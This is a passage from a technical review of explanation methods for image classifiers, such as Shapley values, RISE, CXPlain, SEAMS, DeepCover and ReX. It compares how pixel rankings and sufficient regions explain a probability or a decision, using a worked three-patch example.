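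Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. With 49 cells there are about 563 trillion possible masks, so even 8,000 is a tiny sample. Nearly all masks keep between 14 and 35 cells, so RISE hardly ever tests an almost complete or almost empty image. If five cells are sufficient on their own, RISE will probably never test them without many others.

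### Shapley values

Shapley values give equal weight to every number of patches, from none to all but one. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the profit of a joint venture among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the same idea to explain single predictions. The members become features and the profit becomes the classifier's output. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and d is the number of features, the score of feature i is

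$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all features. An equivalent calculation is easier to follow. Start from an empty image, add the patches one at a time, and record how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
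|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| B, C, A | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| C, A, B | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.377 | 0.277 | 0.277 |

Each row adds up to 0.93, the difference between the whole image at 0.98 and the empty one at 0.05, so the averages do too. We can therefore say that A accounts for about 40% of the rise and B and C for about 30% each. The scores from one-at-a-time removal add up to only 0.69, which doesn't match any change in the example. Shapley values are also equal for features with identical effects and 0 for a feature that never changes the output.

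The two methods score patch A differently, though neither is wrong. One-at-a-time removal measures only what a patch adds when all the others are already present. A adds just 0.03 then, because B and C already produce a confident prediction. The Shapley calculation also counts the four orders in which A is added before B and C are both present, where it adds 0.55. B and C each add little until the other is present, so removal attributes the full loss of the pair to each of them, while the Shapley calculation divides the pair's gain between them.

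Removal scores and Shapley values differ even more when evidence is redundant. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, and a classifier gives "seal" a score of 0.05 when neither is visible and 0.95 when one or both are. Removing either seal alone doesn't change the classifier's score, so each seal has a removal score of 0, but each has a Shapley value of 0.45. Removal scores are the right choice for predicting what would happen if one part of the full photograph were covered, but they are a poor guide to where the evidence came from.

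### Faster Shapley values for vision transformers

An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of features. With 16 patches, that takes 65,536 runs, or about a minute at 1,000 runs a second. A standard vision transformer has 196 patches, so there are about 10⁵⁹ subsets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used sampling instead. KernelSHAP, a widely used later method, tests a sample of subsets and fits a score to each patch so that the scores of the kept patches add up as closely as possible to the measured output.

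Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, train a second transformer, ViT Shapley, to predict the scores in a single pass. They train it without any correct Shapley values.

1. Take a training image and a random subset of its patches, with very small and very large subsets more likely than medium-sized ones.
2. Have the explaining network score every patch, then shift all the scores by the same amount so that they add up to the total change in probability.
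3. Add up the scores of the patches in the subset and compare the result with the change that those patches really cause.
4. Adjust the explaining network to reduce the squared difference.

Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that exact Shapley values minimise this error. Covert and colleagues prove that the network's average distance from the exact values falls to zero as its training error approaches the minimum. But nobody knows that minimum in advance, so the training error can't guarantee that the scores for a particular photograph are accurate.

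On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 runs of the classifier per image to match ViT Shapley's accuracy. Training ViT Shapley took about 19 hours, and 60 hours on a larger set of X-rays. At 1,000 runs a second, KernelSHAP would need two minutes per image, so 19 hours of training saves time overall after about 570 images. When patches were removed in ranked order, the average probability was 0.69 with ViT Shapley's ranking, 0.86 with RISE's and 0.92 with one-at-a-time removal, where lower is better.

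ViT Shapley scores describe a slightly altered copy of the classifier. Jain and colleagues had found that retraining on partly hidden images made little difference for transformers. But Covert and colleagues found that predictions drifted once more than about a quarter of the patches were missing, so they first retrained the classifier on such images to reproduce its original predictions. Anyone who uses ViT Shapley should therefore check that the retrained copy agrees with the original on the images of interest.

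Several later methods reduce the computation further. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) attaches a small side network to the classifier, which produces Shapley values alongside the prediction without changing it. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains explainer networks on noisy estimates that take little computation and whose errors partly cancel out over many examples. This can fail if the estimates are too noisy, and it is hard to know beforehand how accurate they need to be. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) extends trained explainers to models that answer questions about pictures, and scores the words of the question as well as the image patches.

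Other researchers improve the estimate for a single image without training an explainer. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that the scores depend only on the difference between the model's output for each subset of patches and its output for the remaining patches. In the example, the difference between A alone and B with C is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35. The method therefore fits a model only to these differences. Its tests include a vision transformer with the image cut into a 4 by 4 grid, so that exact values can be computed for comparison.

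*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines this trick with choosing subsets based on the results so far. It tests the pair of subsets likely to reduce the uncertainty about the scores the most, and reports how uncertain each score remains. Choosing subsets takes up to 1,634 times less computation than with its predecessor. With a few thousand runs, it was on average more accurate than methods with a fixed plan given the same total time, provided each run took at least a tenth of a second. A graphics card can often classify masked photographs faster than that, so the advantage is greatest for slow models.

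### CXPlain

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, also train a network to predict scores, but its targets come from one-at-a-time removal. They measure how much the classifier's loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer, increases when a feature is missing. With ε for the loss on the whole image and ε₋ᵢ for the loss without feature i, the score is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{-i} - \varepsilon}{\sum_j (\varepsilon_{-j} - \varepsilon)}$$

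The scores add up to 1, so each is a share of the total reduction in loss. With the usual loss, −log p for the correct class, removing A from the three patches raises the loss by 0.031, and removing either B or C raises it by 0.411. The shares are 3.6% for A and 48.2% each for B and C.

Schwab and Karlen build the training set by running the classifier on each whole image and then once with each feature masked. This takes N(p + 1) runs for N images with p features, or 197,000 runs for 1,000 images with 196 patches each. The explaining network then learns to predict the shares from the image alone, so it can explain a new photograph in one pass without the correct label. When the label is known, the network is unnecessary, because 197 runs of the classifier give the shares directly.

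The shares have two weaknesses. First, they don't reflect how large the total was. Suppose a photograph shows two seals and some ice. If removing either seal raises the loss by 0.001 and removing the ice raises it by 0.002, the ice gets a share of 50%, although none of the removals matters. Second, the shares lie between 0 and 1 only if no removal reduces the loss. When a classifier is wrong, removing the patches that caused the error should reduce the loss, so the formula works worst on misclassified images.

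Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two classifiers. One told handwritten 8s from 3s with 99.85% accuracy, and the other told gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. They divided each image into 14 by 14 groups of pixels, masked the highest-ranked 10% of a digit or 30% of a photograph, and recorded the drop in log-odds on 100 test images.

On the digits, CXPlain did about as well as the best competitor, DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from signals inside the classifier. CXPlain did significantly better when its explaining network was a U-Net than when it was a plain network not designed for the layout of images. On the photographs, CXPlain caused a significantly larger drop than LIME, the best of the other methods. It was also much faster than LIME and KernelSHAP, which each used 10,000 masked copies of every image. The explaining network for the photographs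 took about six minutes to train, not counting the runs needed to compute the shares.

This is good evidence that a network can learn useful removal scores, but only for two easy tasks with two classes each. The test also favours CXPlain, which was trained on the effects of removing pixels. In CXPlain's favour, Schwab and Karlen point out that its map for one photograph concentrated on the gorilla, while LIME and KernelSHAP also highlighted the wall behind it. This argument is weak, because a wall might help a classifier tell a gorilla in a zoo from a zebra on grass.

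CXPlain can also estimate the uncertainty of its scores. Schwab and Karlen train several explaining networks, each on a random sample of the training images drawn with replacement. The final score is the median of the networks' scores, and the width of the range containing the middle 90% of those scores measures the uncertainty.

To test this, they ranked the pixels of 100 unseen digits by the true drop in log-odds and compared each pixel's rank with its predicted rank. Among the top 2.5% of pixels, those with larger errors tended to have wider ranges. Five networks were enough to do significantly better than random uncertainty values, and 100 networks did significantly better than five. The ranges are therefore useful as a warning of ranking errors, at least on digits. But they reflect only how much the networks disagree, so a mistake shared by all the networks, such as one caused by a bad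 filler, would not widen them.

### One ranking for a whole dataset

Each ranking so far describes a single image. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues call such explanations local and those that cover an entire dataset global. A hospital deciding which tests to buy needs a global ranking. A test that decides the diagnosis for one patient in a hundred might rank first for that patient but near the bottom overall.

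In *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017) set aside methods that explain single images, such as Fong and Vedaldi's search and Dabkowski and Gal's masking network. They say such methods are hard to use when a feature's importance has to come from the whole dataset.

Their own method takes a trained network and learns one keep-probability for each feature, shared by all examples. It minimises

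$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p(y \mid x \odot z) + \lambda \sum_j z_j\Big]$$

where y is the correct label and z_j is 1 if feature j is kept and 0 if it is dropped. A feature that the network needs ends up with a high keep-probability, and the probabilities give the ranking. The objective resembles the preservation game, except that one mask has to work for every example. The penalty weight λ again affects the result. If it is too high, the method drops nearly everything, and if it is too low, it keeps nearly everything, which leaves little to rank by.

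In one simulation, the target depended on the products of pairs of features, so neither member of a pair was informative alone, much like patches B and C. Twenty of the 40 features affected the target, to different degrees. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking and the true ranking.

| Method | All 40 features | 20 informative features | Top 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout Feature Ranking | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.949 |
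| Replace one feature with its mean | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.949 |
| Random forest | 0.904 | 0.983 | 0.885 |
| Each feature's own correlation with the target | −0.041 | −0.100 | 0.105 |

Looking at each feature by itself fails completely here. But replacing one feature at a time with its mean and measuring the increase in loss works as well as Dropout Feature Ranking, because the other member of the pair is still present. Dropout Feature Ranking had a clearer advantage on real data, such as 515,345 songs with 90 features each. It sometimes did worse when only the top one or two features were kept, perhaps because it searches for a good combination instead of the best single feature.

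The method makes sense for medical records. On data from 4,000 intensive care patients, it ranked a score for consciousness first and urine output second as predictors of death in hospital. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranked them in the opposite order. The consciousness score alone predicted death significantly better than urine output alone. The method wouldn't be much use for photographs, because the pixel in a given position might show a seal in one picture and sky in the next.

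### How grouping changes the scores

Nearly every method above groups pixels to save time, and the grouping affects the ranking. If we treat B and C as a single patch, the Shapley value of A falls from 0.377 to 0.290 and the merged patch gets 0.640. A drops from first place to last, although the image and classifier are the same. The merged patch also gets more than B and C had together, so adding the scores of small patches doesn't give the score of the region they form.

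A square grid can cut an object in half or combine part of it with the background. *ShapBPT* (2026) instead divides the image into a hierarchy of regions that follow its content, and scores those regions. Its maps did better than those of earlier methods in several tests and in a study of 20 people's preferences. The preferences are weak evidence of accuracy, because people may simply like maps that follow the outlines of objects. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that some of the properties that define Shapley values are unsuitable for images. Because a ranking depends so much on the grouping, it would be sensible to repeat it with a second grouping before relying on the order.

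### What the scores leave out

One number per feature can't show which features depend on each other. Adding the Shapley values of B and C to the 0.05 for an empty image gives a probability of about 0.60 for the two patches together, but the classifier gives them 0.95. The scores average the effect of the pair over all the orders in which patches can be added, including those in which one patch is added long before the other.

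Very different classifiers can therefore have the same Shapley values. Suppose a second classifier gives A alone 0.25 instead of 0.60, gives B and C together 0.60 instead of 0.95, and otherwise matches the table. The first value minus the second is still −0.35, so all three Shapley values stay the same. But at a threshold of 0.9, B and C are enough for the first classifier, while only the whole image is enough for the second.

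## What changes when the predicted probability is explained and not the decision?

With a decision threshold of 0.5, the smallest sufficient region contains just enough pixels to keep the probability above 0.5, whether the original prediction was 0.98 or 0.62. We can't tell from the regions why one prediction is nearly certain and the other is not. Most feature rankings divide the probability itself among the features, so they at least address that question.

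The difference matters when people use the probability as well as the decision. A doctor may respond differently to a cancer risk of 0.62 and one of 0.98, even if both are above the threshold for further tests. It also matters when a photograph shows two objects and the classifier gives each about 0.45, because no class reaches a high threshold. Some pixels may also lower the probability, but a search for pixels that keep the decision can leave them out.

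In a washbasin photograph that Kelly and Chockler studied, the classifier gave "washbasin" a probability of 0.60 on the whole image but 0.757 on a set of pixels whose removal changed the top class to "toilet seat". To bring the probability back down to 0.60, they had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the image. The added pixels lowered the probability, even though the classifier also labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone.

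In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) measured how far the predicted probability can fall when an explanation guarantees only the decision. They studied boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees to get the log-odds, and used tabular data, not images. They also used the strict definition of sufficiency, under which the class must stay the same whatever values the other features take. For one census record with a predicted probability of 0.98, five of the 14 features were enough to guarantee the class, but changing the other nine could lower the probability to 0.51. When they required the explanation to preserve at least half of the original log-odds, they found six features that guaranteed a probability of at least 0.89. This second explanation dropped occupation and age from the original five features and added three new ones.

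The table gives averages for records predicted to be in the positive class.

| Data (number of features) | Original probability | Guaranteed when keeping the class | Features needed | Guaranteed when keeping 75% of the log-odds | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Census records (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushrooms (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
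| Email (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest, but they compare it with the total number of features in the data. For email, the six extra features are about 10% of the 57 available, but they make the explanation 44% longer. For mushrooms, the explanation becomes more than twice as long.

### Which output each method explains

The methods described so far explain several different outputs.

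| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues | raw class score |
| Fixed-area search of Fong and colleagues | raw class score |
| Sliding square, Fong and Vedaldi's search, RISE, ViT Shapley | probability |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | logarithm of the probability for the kept part, a power of the probability for the rest |
| Zintgraf and colleagues, FIDO | log-odds |
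| CXPlain | loss, usually minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability |
| Sufficient input subsets | whether the output reaches a threshold |
| ReX | whether the top class stays the same |

Switching from probability to log-odds often doesn't change the smallest sufficient region or the ranking of patches. A threshold of 0.9 on the probability is the same as a threshold of 2.20 on the log-odds, so the smallest sufficient region stays the same. Ranking patches by how much the score drops when each is removed alone also gives the same order on both scales, because every drop is measured from the score of the same whole image. In the three-patch example, the drops of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.33 for A, B and C become 0.95, 3.27 and 3.27 in log-odds.

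The scale matters when a method combines changes that start from different probabilities, as Shapley values do. For example, raising the probability from 0.95 to 0.98 adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.10 to 0.22. The scale also matters when a search weighs the output against the size of the mask. Unlike the log-odds, the raw score can rise while the probability falls.

### The three patches on other scales

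To explain a decision with Shapley values, we can set the output to 1 when the probability reaches the threshold and to 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, the output is 1 only for B with C and for the whole image. The table compares the resulting Shapley values with those for the probability from the previous section.

| Output explained | A | B | C | A's share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
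| Decision at 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decision at 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 66.7 |
| Probability | 0.377 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 40.5 |
| Log-odds | 2.37 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 34.7 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 1.46 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 49.2 |

For the decision at 0.9, the ranking agrees with the smallest sufficient region, which is B and C. At 0.5, the region is A alone, and A ranks first. The ranking and the region seemed to conflict in earlier sections because the ranking explained the probability, while the region explained a decision.

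A predicted probability equals the share of thresholds between 0 and 1 that it passes. For example, a probability of 0.60 passes every threshold up to 0.60 and fails every higher one. The Shapley values for the probability are therefore the Shapley values for the decision, averaged over all these thresholds.

| Thresholds | Smallest sufficient region | Width of range | A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
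| 0.05 to 0.10 | any one patch | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | A | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | any two patches | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | B and C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | all three | 0.03 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Outside these ranges all the values are 0, because either everything passes or nothing does. Multiplying each value by the width of its range and adding the products gives 0.377 for A and 0.277 each for B and C. A ranks first because it is enough by itself over the widest range of thresholds, but that range is irrelevant to someone who only uses the threshold of 0.9.

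The log-odds stretch the ranges near 0 and 1. The range from 0.10 to 0.60, where A does best, makes up 54% of the total rise in probability but only 38% of the total rise in log-odds, so A's lead shrinks. A more confident classifier would reverse the order on log-odds. If it gave B and C together 0.99 instead of 0.95, and the whole image 0.995 instead of 0.98, A would still lead on probability by 0.37 to 0.29, but B and C would each lead A on log-odds by 2.97 to 2.29. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that a tree-based model's most important features also come in a different order on the two scales.

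The two classifiers at the end of the previous section also have different Shapley values for the decision, even though their values for the probability are the same. At a threshold of 0.9, the second classifier needs all three patches, so each patch has a Shapley value of one third.

### A million simulated predictions

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the three outputs lead to different explanations. Their model has two independent, normally distributed features, and its log-odds are a constant plus the two features. The decision is positive if the log-odds are at least 0. They computed Shapley values for a million simulated cases, averaging over the possible values of any missing feature.

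The table gives the percentage of cases in which two outputs disagreed when the features' standard deviations were 2 and 1 and the average log-odds were 1.

| Outputs compared | Different sign for a feature (%) | Different top feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Probability and decision | 16.8 | 5.2 |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.9 | 10.8 |

When both features varied very little, the explanations of the log-odds and the probability almost always agreed, because the curve linking the two quantities is nearly straight over a short range. When both features varied a great deal, the explanations of the probability and the decision almost always agreed, because nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1. So if a classifier's probabilities are almost always this extreme, it makes little difference whether we explain them or its decisions.

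Their example of a loan application shows how the top feature can change. A bank accepts an application if its log-odds are at least 0, and each of two features adds 0.1, so the two are equally important to the log-odds. But the first feature varies widely between applicants and the second hardly at all. Knowing the first therefore makes acceptance almost certain, since the second can rarely cancel it, while knowing only the second says little about the decision. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, the Shapley values for the decision are 0.48 and 0.02.

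Kumar and Chandran conclude that people should explain the output they use: the decision when accepting or rejecting a loan, and the probability when estimating the risk of default. This is sensible, but an explanation of the decision can change abruptly near the threshold, where a tiny change in one feature flips the outcome. Their percentages are also a poor guide to how often such disagreements would occur with image classifiers, because the two features in the simulation never interact on the log-odds scale, whereas B and C in the three-patch example are nearly useless without each other.

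### Preserving an output or maximising it

A search can also explain the probability by looking for a small mask that keeps it the same or one that makes it as high as possible, but these are different goals.

The fixed-area search of Fong and colleagues maximises the class score, so about 15% of the porcupine photograph could score higher than the whole. Such a mask shows the strongest evidence for "porcupine", but it can't explain why the whole image scored lower, because the search can leave out whatever lowered the score.

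Suppose the three-patch image has a fourth patch, D, that shows a second object. The classifier gives the class a probability of 0.62 with all four patches, and the probabilities from the original table when D is missing. A search for the highest probability keeps A, B and C, which give 0.98. A search that penalises any departure from 0.62 would reject that set, but it might choose A alone, which gives 0.60. It could therefore also miss D, because a mask can match the probability without containing the evidence both for and against the class. Removing D alone raises the probability by 0.36, so a ranking by single removals would give D a negative score.

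Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, proposed an early method for preserving an output. They replace the pixels outside a set S with random values, which gives a new image y, and measure the expected distortion

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - f(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The explanation is then the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. A rise in the output adds as much distortion as an equal fall, and distortion also increases when the output varies more between replacements. If the original probability is 0.62 and the replacements give 0.98 half the time and 0.26 the other half, the average is still 0.62, but the distortion is 0.065.

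Preserving a decision is the special case in which the output can only be 0 or 1. A distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2 then means that the decision stays the same with probability at least δ.

### How SEAMS preserves the probability

SEAMS, the 2026 method of Trędowicz and colleagues, searches for a mask whose output is close to the original. With g for the output to preserve, x̃ for the edited image, 𝒜 for a random change such as a crop or rotation, and α for the share of the image that the mask may keep, it minimises

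$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \rVert^2\big] + 2\alpha$$

The search works as follows.

1. Record the output for the original photograph, which stays fixed as the target.
2. Start with an equal value for every pixel and α = 0.25. Rescale the values so that their average is α, and cut off anything above 1. Raising one pixel's value therefore lowers the others.
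3. Fill the removed parts with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a copy that has been strongly distorted and recoloured.
4. Change the edited image at random, run the classifier, and compute the objective, averaged over four distorted copies.
5. Adjust the pixel values and α by gradient descent, and repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 2,000 iterations.

The method can explain classes that are almost tied. A small vision transformer gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Trędowicz and colleagues ran the search once for each class. The mask for "ice cream" marked the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" marked the brown sauce on top. A search that preserved just the top class would have explained only "ice cream".

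SEAMS still trades accuracy against size with a fixed weight. A fall of 0.1 in the probability adds only 0.01 to the objective, as much as keeping another 0.5% of the image. The weight also has more influence on uncertain predictions. A fall from 0.98 to zero adds 0.96, but a fall from 0.47 to zero adds only 0.22, so there is less benefit in keeping extra pixels for the ice cream than for a confident prediction.

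Trędowicz and colleagues tested the masks by keeping the highest-ranked pixels and filling in the rest with Rong and colleagues' method, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. The table gives the average probability of the target class for a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For the last column, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and averaged over the whole range, so lower values are better.

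| Method | Top 10% kept (%) | Top 20% kept (%) | Top pixels removed first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 53.4 | 23.2 |
| Fixed-area search | 23.7 | 47.7 | 44.4 |

DAVE, integrated gradients and LeGrad build their maps from gradients, while iGOS++ optimises a mask. SEAMS is clearly the best at finding a small set of pixels that keeps the predicted probability high, but iGOS++ and LeGrad are better at finding pixels whose removal lowers it. These results fit the difference between sufficient and destroying regions.

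The comparison is less impressive because the filler can reconstruct much of a photograph from evenly scattered pixels. On 100 images with the smaller ViT-S/16, SEAMS gave 58.8% and a random 10% of the pixels gave 51.6%. The lead was larger on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, where SEAMS gave 67.7% and the random pixels gave 43.9%.

The test also rewards a high probability, whereas SEAMS is meant to preserve the original one. SEAMS reached the probability of the whole image with about 20% of the pixels kept, then stayed level. Methods with negative scores, such as integrated gradients, produced higher probabilities than the whole image because the pixels they removed first were evidence against the class. Integrated gradients therefore scored 83.1% over the full range of mask sizes, compared with 80.2% for SEAMS. A fairer test of SEAMS would measure the average gap between the probabilities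 for the masked and whole images, and count a rise as an error.

### Averaging over the unseen features

In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck treat the features outside the explanation as unknown. They look for at most k features that give the highest expected probability, averaged over the values that the unknown features could plausibly take:

$$\max_{|S| \le k}\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid x_S\big]$$

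If several sets tie, they choose the one whose values are most likely to occur together.

The main alternative is the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision stays the same once the unknown features are filled in. Wang and colleagues object that this measure doesn't distinguish a predicted probability just above the threshold from one of 0.99, and that doctors care more about a patient's probability of having cancer than about a yes-or-no answer. Suppose one set of features always gives a predicted probability of 0.91, while another gives 0.99 in 95% of cases and 0.50 in the rest. At a threshold of 0.9, the first set has the higher same-decision probability (1 against 0.95), but the second has the higher expected probability (0.97 against 0.91).

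A high expected probability still gives some assurance about the decision. If T is the threshold and U is the highest probability that any filling can produce, Wang and colleagues prove that the same-decision probability is at least

$$\frac{\text{expected probability} - T}{U - T}$$

If the expected probability is 0.95 and U = 1, the decision holds at least 90% of the time with a threshold of 0.5, but is only guaranteed to hold at least 50% of the time with a threshold of 0.9.

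They tested the method on classifiers made of decision trees, for which they could compute the average efficiently. One classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s. The table gives averages over 50 images, with the log-odds counted in favour of the predicted digit.

| Explanation | Expected log-odds | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Their method, as many pixels as Anchors | 1.57 | 0.86 |
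| Their method, 10 pixels | 3.11 | 0.99 |
| Their method, 30 pixels | 3.75 | 1.00 |

Going from 10 to 30 pixels hardly affects the decision but still increases the confidence. Anchors had a target same-decision probability of 0.95 but reached only 0.66. Part of this gap probably arises because Anchors tests its own altered images, while Wang and colleagues measured the probability with their own model of how the pixels vary together. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) adds that Anchors doesn't guarantee the size of its explanations, since it keeps adding features until it reaches its target.

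Computing the exact average isn't practical for a deep network and a photograph. The closest equivalent for photographs is FIDO, which samples possible fillings from a generator.

Wang and colleagues maximise the expected probability, so their method has the same limitation as the porcupine mask. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.62, it might return symptoms that give an expected risk of 0.90 and leave out the reassuring test result that lowered the prediction. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) gives a definition that suits risk scores better, a minimal set of features that keeps the output close to its original value with a chosen high probability. With a tolerance of 0.05, the output would have to stay between 0.57 and 0.67 for most fillings, so the symptoms alone would not qualify.

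Some recent work still defines sufficiency by the decision. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for one small set of features that explains a whole classifier. They score a set by the chance that two random inputs with the same values for those features get the same label. A set could score perfectly even if the classifier gave that label a probability of 0.51 for one input and 0.99 for the other.

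## When do a region and a ranking disagree, and can one be turned into the other?

In the three-patch example, the smallest sufficient region is A at a threshold of 0.5, and B with C at 0.9. No ranking can have both regions as its top patches. A must rank first to match the first region, but then the top two patches include A, which isn't in the second region. Taking more patches from a ranking never removes the earlier ones, whereas the smallest sufficient region can lose a patch when the threshold rises.

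A ranking can match the smallest regions at every threshold only if each region contains the smaller ones, no matter how we calculate the scores.

### When the two agree

The regions fit inside each other when patches contribute independently. Suppose the log-odds are −3 for an empty image, and patches A, B and C add 4, 2 and 1, whatever else is visible. The probability is then 0.73 with A alone, 0.95 with A and B, and 0.98 with all three. The best set of any size consists of the patches with the largest contributions, so the top of the ranking is always a smallest sufficient region. Removing patches from the top also lowers the output fastest, so the same ranking gives the smallest destroying regions.

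Full independence isn't required. It is enough that swapping a patch for a higher-ranked one never lowers the output, whatever else is visible. With u(S) for the output when only the patches in S remain, this means

$$u(S \cup \{i\}) \ge u(S \cup \{j\})$$

whenever i ranks above j and S contains neither. We can then turn any region into the top of the ranking by a series of swaps, none of which makes it worse. Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over all orders of adding patches, also produce this ranking, because the difference between two patches' values is a weighted sum of these comparisons.

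The three patches fail this condition. A scores 0.50 higher than B when nothing else is visible, but B scores 0.30 higher than A when C is visible. Redundant evidence can also violate the condition. Suppose one seal gives a score of 0.95, a second seal adds nothing, and some ice raises the score to 0.97. Shapley values rank both seals above the ice, but the best pair is one seal and the ice.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, tested on real data whether a ranking's top features keep the prediction as often as the best set of the same size. They used 50 loan applications and 25 emails, and ranked the features with SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. The best set kept the prediction more often at every size from one to nine features. By definition it can't do worse, but the two would have tied if SHAP's top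 features had been just as good.

### From a ranking to a region

We can still use a ranking to find a sufficient region by adding pixels, highest-ranked first, until the original classification returns. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) does this with DeepCover, which adapts a ranking method from software testing to images. To find a bug, programmers rank lines of code by how often each line runs in failing tests.

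1. Mask a random fifth of the pixels and run the classifier. If the top class stays the same, mask a further sixth of the image next time. If it changes, mask a sixth less.
2. Repeat this for 2,000 masked copies. The adjustments keep the two outcomes roughly balanced.
3. Score each pixel by how closely masking it goes together with a change of class, and sort the pixels by score.
4. Start with an empty image and add pixels from the top of the ranking until the original class returns.

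One of the four scores they use is the Ochiai measure. With n for the number of masked copies of each kind, it is

$$\frac{n(\text{pixel masked, class changed})}{\sqrt{n(\text{pixel masked}) \times n(\text{class changed})}}$$

The paper's definitions count the copies where the pixel is visible and the class changed, which would rank the most important pixels last. The published regions are small, so the program presumably uses the counts above instead.

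This score, computed over all eight combinations of the three patches, is 0.82 each for B and C and 0.61 for A at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 0.87 for A and 0.58 each for B and C. At both thresholds, the highest-scoring patch or patches form the smallest sufficient region. The ranking can match the region both times because DeepCover explains a decision, so changing the threshold gives a new ranking.

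On 1,000 ImageNet images classified by VGG16, at most 10% of the pixels, chosen by DeepCover, were enough to preserve the classification for nearly 40% of the images, about twice as many as with the next best method, the fixed-area search of Fong and colleagues. Sun and colleagues also pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 photographs, so that they knew where the evidence was. DeepCover's top pixels had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the pasted part in 76.7% of the images, compared with 70.7% for the fixed-area search and 55.8% for RISE. RISE was better at precise matches, with an overlap of at least 0.7 in 25.7% of images, compared with 9.8% for DeepCover. But a classifier may need only some of the pasted part, so a good sufficient region could fail this test.

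### How ReX ranks the pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how ReX, the program that repeatedly divides an image into four, ranks the parts. Each part gets a responsibility of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest subset-minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it. At a threshold of 0.5, A has a responsibility of 1 and B and C have 1/2 each. At 0.9, A falls to 0 and B and C stay at 1/2.

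Calculating this exactly for every pixel would take far too long, so ReX approximates it.

1. Divide the image into four rectangles at random, and run the classifier on every combination of them.
2. Give each rectangle its responsibility, based on the combinations that keep the original class.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the class and divide its rectangles again, one at a time, while the others stay visible. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility.
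4. Repeat this from 20 random starting divisions and average the results for each pixel.
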